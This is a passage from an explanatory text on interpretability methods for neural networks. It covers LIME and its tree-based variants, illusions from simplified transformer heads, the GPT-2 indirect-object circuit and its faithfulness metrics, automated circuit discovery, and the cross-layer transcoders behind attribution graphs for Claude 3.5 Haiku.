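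"Why Should I Trust You?" used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 69.0% on the web pages, despite doing worse on the newsgroup posts.

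This is good evidence for using LIME to look for faults, because the accuracy on web pages independently confirmed the problem. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They asked 27 people with some training in machine learning how it told the animals apart. Twelve mentioned snow before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

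Someone checking a whole model can't read an explanation for every input, so Ribeiro and colleagues devised a way to choose a few inputs whose explanations together include the parts with the most weight across the dataset. This avoids showing ten explanations that all concern the same words. But the selection can only use the weights from the local surrogates. In the loan network, the flag has no weight in any of the explanations above, so it would not affect which inputs are chosen.

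### Trees as local surrogates

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) replaces LIME's weighted sum with a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of categories. LIME fits a separate model for each class, so its explanations of why a photograph might show a husky or a wolf can conflict. LIMEtree fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes, so the classes share the same splits. A reader can also follow another branch to see which parts of the photograph would have to be removed to change the prediction.

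An input with d parts has 2^d possible copies, so a tree with up to 2^d leaves can match the network on all of them. For the flagged loan applicant, four leaves are enough. A photograph divided into ten patches may need 1,024 leaves, so the trade-off between size and fidelity also applies to local trees.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, made the splits gradual, like those in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. Their method, NDT-LIME, first grows an ordinary tree on the perturbed copies. An ordinary split gives −1 or +1, depending on whether an input is below or above a threshold. NDT-LIME replaces this with

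tanh(γu)

where u is the distance above the threshold and γ controls how abrupt the change is. It then adjusts the thresholds and other numbers by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to fit the network's outputs more closely.

The researchers compared three surrogates on a network with four hidden layers, trained separately on eight datasets. The table gives R² on perturbed copies.

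| Data | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

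The neural tree did best on seven datasets, and the linear model did best on house prices in Ames, Iowa. An ordinary tree needs many splits to approximate a steady slope, which may explain why it did so badly there and on diabetes. All ten of the other LIME variants the researchers tried also beat the neural tree on the Ames data. One of them, GLIME, scored 0.913 there and also did best on breast cancer, though it still uses a linear model. It differs from LIME mainly in drawing its samples close to the input, whereas LIME draws them widely and gives distant ones little weight. GLIME's results suggest that the choice of samples can matter as much as the type of surrogate, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call the most critical factor for fidelity.

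The researchers also varied the number of hidden layers. They report that the linear model's R² often fell below 0.2 when the network had three or more hidden layers, and that the R² of ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three. The neural trees kept a high R² for the deepest networks. But in the main experiment, which also used a deep network, the linear model never scored below 0.24. Depth may make a network harder to imitate locally, but the dataset also matters.

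The extra fidelity makes the trees harder to read. In these experiments γ was 1, so before any adjustment an input 0.1 above the threshold produced about 0.1 instead of 1. A reader can no longer treat each split as a yes-or-no question. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the trees remain interpretable, but their experiments measured only fidelity, stability and how smoothly the explanations change between similar inputs.

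### Inputs that never occur

These fidelity scores are all measured on perturbed copies, which may be unlike anything the network was built to handle. Real inputs are rarely photographs with grey patches or reviews missing half their words. A surrogate can closely fit the network's odd behaviour on such copies and still misdescribe its behaviour on real inputs.

Even the way of removing a part can change the result. For example, a classifier that associates snow with wolves might give a higher probability of "wolf" when white patches cover the removed parts of a picture than when black patches do. Surrogates fitted with the two colours would then explain different behaviour.

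A variant called DLIME avoids the problem by fitting its linear model to real data. It groups the training cases into clusters and uses the cluster nearest to the input. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that its fidelity was higher than standard LIME's on four datasets and lower on the other four. But they define fidelity on perturbed samples, so these scores can't show which method better describes the network on real cases. DLIME also needs enough real cases near the input, which unusual inputs are least likely to have.

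DLIME gives the same explanation every time, but a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. For example, standard LIME had a stability of 0.999 on the California data (1 means that repeated explanations give the same relative weights), but its fidelity was only 0.297. Researchers have also shown that local surrogates can make a biased model look fair.

LIME can be applied to a language model if the researcher picks one number to explain, such as the probability of a particular next token. Chlenski and colleagues perturbed a prompt in a similar way in the experiment described in the first section, deleting one sentence at a time. Deleting a sentence can leave "she" or "the second option" without a referent, so the model may be responding partly to the resulting incoherence. A weighted sum also can't represent the joint effect of two sentences that matter only in combination, just as it couldn't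 for the flag and b.

### Simplifying a transformer from the inside

Researchers can also build a surrogate by simplifying one part of a network and leaving the rest in place. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, covered in a later section, use a surrogate of this kind, in which transcoders replace the model's MLP layers. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a surrogate still matches the original network on unfamiliar data.

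They simplified attention heads. At each position in a text, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key at each position up to that point. The better the match, the more information the head takes from that position. The researchers tried three simplifications:

- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
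- They made the head take all its information from the position with the best match.

The first two depend on a sample of data, and the team used 1,000 training sequences. The third changes the head in the same way regardless of the data.

### Matching brackets

The first task was to close brackets in the right order. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It appeared to solve the task much as a person might program it. The first layer counted how many brackets were open at each position, and the second found the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

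A simplified network that kept only four of the 32 directions in the second layer's queries and keys made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap between training patterns and new ones.

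The simplified network seems to have kept mainly the difference between odd and even depths. Consider the sequence

( [ { } ]

The next closing bracket must match "(", at depth 1. A head that can distinguish only odd depths from even ones may instead pick "{", at depth 3, because it is more recent. Friedman and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which the simplified head attended to positions an even number of steps from the right one. The simplification discarded the finer information about depth because it accounted for less of the variation, but the network needed that information to handle new patterns.

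The familiar test set was also unusually easy. None of its sequences was longer than 30 tokens, because long sequences almost never repeat a pattern exactly. When the researchers drew fresh sequences the same way as the training data, nearly all had unseen patterns, and the results closely matched those for long sequences with unseen patterns. The simplified network therefore did badly on ordinary new data as well as on data chosen to be difficult. The gap also appeared on unseen patterns of up to 32 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain it.

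The original network's accuracy fell to about 75% on more deeply nested brackets. A version with eight directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right, so someone studying this version would underestimate the network. The third simplification matched the original closely on every other test but did slightly better on deeply nested brackets. Someone relying on it would expect the network to succeed where it sometimes fails, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check.

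### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. The largest difference came from simplifying a single head in one network, on words that had already appeared in the same function. With 16 of the head's 64 directions kept, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. The original network was right in all these cases, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified network. The head seemed to belong to an "induction" mechanism, which finds an earlier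 occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

A researcher would already have seen from the 75% result that the simplified head was a poor substitute, so this example is less misleading than the four directions that looked almost perfect on familiar brackets. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help predict the closing bracket.

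### Choosing data that can expose the gap

A LIME explanation covers the neighbourhood set by σ and by the method of removing parts. The simplified transformer covers the kind of data on which researchers have compared it with the original. As with GPT-4's neuron descriptions, readers can't infer these limits from the explanation itself, so researchers need to state them and then test the surrogate beyond them.

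Choosing tests that will expose a failure is difficult. In a further experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained transformers to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. They found no clear gap between the simplified and original networks on new examples that used a familiar verb in unfamiliar combinations, but a small, consistent gap on examples longer than those in training. A researcher who had tested only new combinations would have concluded that the simplification was safe.

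Building the simplification from more varied data might help. If the sample had included deeply nested brackets, the clusters might have separated those depths. But a rare or weakly represented feature could still account for too little variation to be kept, even if the network depends on it for some inputs. The networks in these experiments were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

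## The circuit GPT-2 uses to choose a name

A circuit consists of the network's own components, unlike a surrogate. The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mary is the right answer because she is the indirect object, the person who receives the apple. The wrong answer is the subject, John. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the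 wrong one.

John appears twice and Mary once, so a person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one left. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit does much the same with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They sorted these 26 heads into seven groups. In the table, a head "attends to" a word when it takes information from that word's position, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject".

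| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
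| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Copy the name if researchers ablate the name movers |

### Path patching

When researchers patch a head in the ordinary way, every later component can respond. A fall in the logit difference then shows that the head matters, but not whether it affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. To test whether a head h directly affects some receiver, such as the final state of the residual stream, they run the model four times:

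1. They run the original sentence and store every head's activation.
2. They run a corrupted sentence and store its activations too. It has the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave an apple to".
3. They run the original sentence with h set to its corrupted activation and every other head fixed at its original one. They record the value that reaches the receiver.
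4. They run the original sentence again, give the receiver the recorded value and let the rest of the model proceed normally.

In the third run, the other heads can't change, so h can't affect the receiver through them, but it can still do so through MLP layers, which the researchers recompute.

They started at the output and worked backwards. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 at the final word greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 out of 1. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the representation of a name through each head's output weights. The name's logit was among the five highest over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

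Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its penalty in training when it is wrong.

The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". The researchers used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads that affected them. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first appeared. The researchers separated the signals by patching in activations from altered sentences, and found that

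logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. When only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the experiment gave −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The model therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself.

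One step further back were the duplicate token and induction heads, which supply the position. The next step back led to the previous token heads, which the induction heads need in order to find "went".

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If GPT-2 small chooses a name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the claim about repetition, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of the example without knowing the circuit. The model still favored the right name in most cases, and the analysis doesn't explain how.

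A larger gap is that Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads and left all the MLP layers in place. When they ablated every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between words, but not for everything the model does with it.

### Heads that take over

Each group has several heads, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads were now copying the name. The researchers excluded heads that belonged to another group, chose the eight with the largest effects, and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names,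 and two had favoured "John". After the ablation, one of the negative heads also switched to supporting the right answer.

This is a serious problem for ablation as a test of importance. The name movers do much of the copying in the intact model, yet someone who ablated them and measured only the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour when a model recalls facts, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. It also raises the question of whether the layer that acts in the intact model or the one that compensates is responsible for the answer.

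Wang and colleagues thought the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average but varied widely between prompts, and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Part of it came from the rescaling at the end of the model, which can magnify what remains in the residual stream after an ablation. Some of the apparent repair may therefore not involve a dedicated backup component.

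### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit on three criteria they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They ablated heads by replacing each activation with its average over corrupted sentences from the same template. This removes information about which names appear but keeps the grammar. The circuit includes each of its heads only at specified word positions, so it contains 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and position.

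The faithfulness test compares the circuit's logit difference with the full model's. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. The test compares only outputs, so a good result doesn't establish faithfulness in the sense used in the first section.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit something the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them performs perfectly. To expose the omission, researchers can ablate that pathway in both the circuit and the model. The circuit then fails, while the model carries on with the other pathway. Completeness therefore requires that

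|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small for every set of heads K in the circuit, where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model. There are too many sets to check them all. The difference was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

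Minimality requires every head to make a difference, at least after some other heads are ablated. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some only just passed. For two of the backup heads, the logit difference changed only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after the name movers and negative heads were ablated.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backup heads and three others. Its gap was only 0.1, so it achieved about 97% of the model's performance, more than the full circuit did. One likely reason is that it lacked the two negative heads, which work against the answer. However, ablating random sets of heads or whole groups showed that it was less complete, so choosing between the two circuits by performance alone would have meant picking the worse explanation.

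### The circuit faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% treats a logit difference of zero as no performance at all. Later researchers usually measure a baseline instead and calculate the circuit faithfulness score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. The score can go above 1 or below 0.

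Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3.1, the full model 3.5 and the baseline 0.5. The score is (3.1 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or about 0.87. Lowering the baseline to −2 raises the score to (3.1 + 2)/(3.5 + 2), or about 0.93, even though the circuit still falls short of the model by 0.4. A baseline near −2 is realistic. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an average logit difference of −1.97 on the name task for random circuits drawn from outside the one under study, compared with 3.55 for the full model.

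The score becomes erratic when researchers explain a single answer, as attribution graphs do, instead of a whole task. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) scored multiple-choice questions by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, the model scored −0.04, the baseline −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The difference between the model and the baseline was so small that f was 2.15. On another, the model scored 0.17, lower than its 0.39 on the corrupted question. The circuit scored 0.09, worse than both, but f was still 1.32.

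Wu and Barez propose a score that stays between 0 and 1 and treats doing better than the model as an error too:

1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1)

It gives 0 for the first question and 0.68 for the second. This removes the extreme values, but the result still depends on the baseline.

### How the ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit with small changes to the method. They kept the original measure, the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

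| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use the activation from one corrupted sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher |
| Average over more corrupted sentences | Higher |
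| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Ablating connections at specific positions corresponds most closely to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median score well over 100%. If they had used this test, they would have had less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different connections.

The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average. But it recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and those scores average 137.5%. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

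Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over corrupted sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, because a name comes next in all of those sentences. Setting activations to zero destroys this information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name should come next. Both circuits can be correct, but for different tasks. A score of 87% therefore means little unless the researchers also state how they ablated the rest of the model.

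### Comparing the circuit with chance

A percentage also doesn't show whether a circuit is unusually good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests, three of them strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
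- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The name circuit failed all three tests, although two circuits that researchers had built into small networks by hand passed them. But the equivalence test ignores how much the circuit and the model differ, so a circuit that was always very slightly worse than the model would fail it. The minimality result is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections with little effect on how well it matched the model.

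The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It matched the model significantly more closely than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. This is strong evidence that Wang and colleagues found components that matter for the task, even if their circuit is incomplete and includes some irrelevant components.

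A result from Shi and colleagues casts doubt on using damage from ablation as a measure. When they ablated by replacing activations with those from corrupted sentences, ablating the whole model did less harm than ablating the circuit alone. Ablating the whole model produces its normal response to the corrupted sentence, while ablating only the circuit leaves it with a mixture of two sentences, which may be worse than either.

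### Automated discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit through a long series of experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher chooses a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each and a threshold τ. ACDC starts with the whole model and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces one incoming connection with its value from the corrupted prompt and measures how far the predictions move from the original model's. It removes the connection permanently if

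D(without the connection) − D(with it) < τ

where D is the distance between the current circuit's predictions and those of the full model. A higher τ therefore gives a smaller circuit.

For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the name task, every head in the circuit it found was among Wang and colleagues' 26. But its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and it failed in some settings.

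ACDC can also miss redundant connections. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, removing the first has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit performs well but contains only one of the two connections, and the order of the search determines which.

The method is slow because each connection needs a new run of the model. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every connection from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates how steeply the performance measure L changes with each activation e. The estimated effect of corrupting a connection is

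ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) × ∂L/∂e

For an activation with many numbers, the researcher adds up the products. They then rank the connections by the size of this estimate and keep the top ones.

The estimate assumes that L changes linearly. Suppose L = 1 − e², and corruption changes e from 1 to 0. The real change in L is 1, but the slope at e = 1 is −2, so the estimate is 2. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Here, using e = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives an estimate of 1.25.

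Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on the name and year tasks. However, comparing its estimates with the effects of real patching in a small model gave an R² of only 0.27. A method can therefore rank connections usefully without measuring their effects accurately. They recommend using edge attribution patching to discard most connections, then running ACDC on the rest.

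Agreement with an earlier circuit is also a weak standard, because that circuit may be wrong. A method would be marked correct for including the 20% that Shi and colleagues found removable. Tests on networks with known workings, covered in a later section, avoid this problem. An AI agent that searches for circuits may also recall the answer from memory instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, describes the name circuit, including the roles and numbers of individual heads.

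### One circuit for two tasks

All these methods average a connection's importance over a set of prompts and return one circuit. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption is false.

The researchers combined pairs of tasks. One pair was addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model has to remember which object is in which box. A typical entity-binding prompt puts a key in one box and a rose in another, then stops where the model has to name what one of the boxes contains. Using EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found one circuit for each task and one for an equal mixture of the two, each containing the top 5% of the model's connections.

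| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit made for each task did badly on the other, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. But the circuit from the mixture scored at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both.

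But the mixed circuit was mostly a union of parts from the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Other pairs of tasks, models and methods gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has plenty of room for two mechanisms.

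The loan network from the first section shows why the score can't detect this. A circuit that contains both h₁ and h₂ reproduces every decision, so it gets a perfect score on any mixture of applications, even though h₁ determines the decisions on unflagged applications and h₂ determines those on flagged ones. The score measures whether the circuit contains enough components to produce each answer, so it can be perfect even when different components produce different answers.

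Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. In the loan network, h₁ is on for 49% of applications and h₂ for 1%. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the score by 0.49 on average, and setting h₂ to zero lowers it by 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would remove h₂.

### Different versions of one task

Even a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks: choosing a name, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter. Some sentences in the name task had three people instead of two, and others had letters instead of names. The researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation could explain.

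They compared 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. The total depends heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In one of those comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

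For the name task, only three of 21 pairs transferred both ways, and none of those three was in GPT-2 small. Because Wang and colleagues' 15 templates all have the same basic structure, this result makes it risky to describe their circuit as how GPT-2 chooses names in general. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The circuits for the name task formed distinct clusters, and the heads received different signals in each cluster. For prompts in different languages, the model often reused the same heads but sent different signals between them. A list of heads could therefore look the same for two prompts that the model handles differently.

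### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to sort the prompts into groups before averaging, then use the same method as before to find a separate circuit for each group. For the loan network, this would ideally give one circuit for unflagged applications and another for flagged ones.

To form the groups, they estimate the importance of every connection separately for each prompt. They mark the connections that account for 99% of the total importance, compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt using principal components, and apply a standard clustering algorithm. They don't give the algorithm any information about which task a prompt came from.

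When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences into four groups of name prompts and three of sequences. The circuits for the name groups scored well on name prompts and close to zero on almost all the sequences, and the circuits for the sequence groups showed the reverse. Circuits for random groups worked on both tasks, as the mixed circuit had.

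The results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, the method largely separated the two variants, but the resulting circuits showed a clear split in performance for only four pairs, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also told the algorithm how many variants to look for in these tests, a number that someone studying an unfamiliar task would not know.

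The grouping step therefore fixes the averaging problem when the mechanisms are very different, but it can miss subtler differences. Any errors in the importance estimates also carry over into the groups. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and someone still has to work out what each group has in common.

Sorting prompts can't separate mechanisms that operate on the same prompt. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found such mechanisms in seven models, including GPT-2 small, that had to close between one and four parentheses in a line of code. Many heads and neurons independently promoted an answer, some reliably and others not, and the models made mistakes when the unreliable ones outweighed the rest. In CodeLlama-7b, one head gave the right answer almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. A circuit that matched this model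 on a single prompt could still contain several competing mechanisms.

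## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

A circuit made of attention heads shows which parts of a network matter, but researchers still have to work out what each head does. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a way to trace an answer through sparse features instead. People can label many of these features with a concept, such as "Texas". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

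The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the next token on a single prompt. The method combines all three kinds of explanation. Researchers fit a surrogate to part of the network, trace pathways through the surrogate, and then describe the features on those pathways in words. Each stage introduces errors that carry into the later stages.

### Replacing the MLP layers

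The surrogate imitates the MLP layers with sparse features. The simplest version has a separate transcoder for each layer, but Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers, and D₁₃ holds the weights with which layer 1's features contribute to layer 3. Training minimises

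Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖d‖a)

The first sum compares the predictions with the real MLP outputs y, layer by layer. The second penalizes active features. Here a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the overall size of its output weights, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh rises quickly and then levels off, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The team also studied an 18-layer research model, for which a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%.

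Cross-layer features shorten the paths through the graphs. A network often strengthens the same concept over several layers, and separate transcoders represent each repetition as a new feature. When the research model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

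The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the real network does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For the research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error.

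The errors build up because each layer of the replacement model takes the imperfect output of earlier layers as input. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only the last few MLP layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

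### Matching the network on one prompt

A surrogate that disagrees with the network half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, this model keeps the original network's attention patterns and normalisation values from its run on that prompt, and adds a correction at each layer. The correction is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction:

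ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The local replacement model therefore matches the network exactly on that prompt. But this equation holds for any ŷ, even random numbers from an untrained transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder has learned how the network works.

Suppose a surrogate for the loan network from the first section has a single feature equal to a, and its score is a − 0.5. For a flagged applicant with a = 0 and b = 1, the network's score is 0.5 and the surrogate's is −0.5, so the correction is 1. If b changes to 0, the network's score falls to −0.5, but the corrected surrogate's score stays at 0.5 because the correction is fixed.

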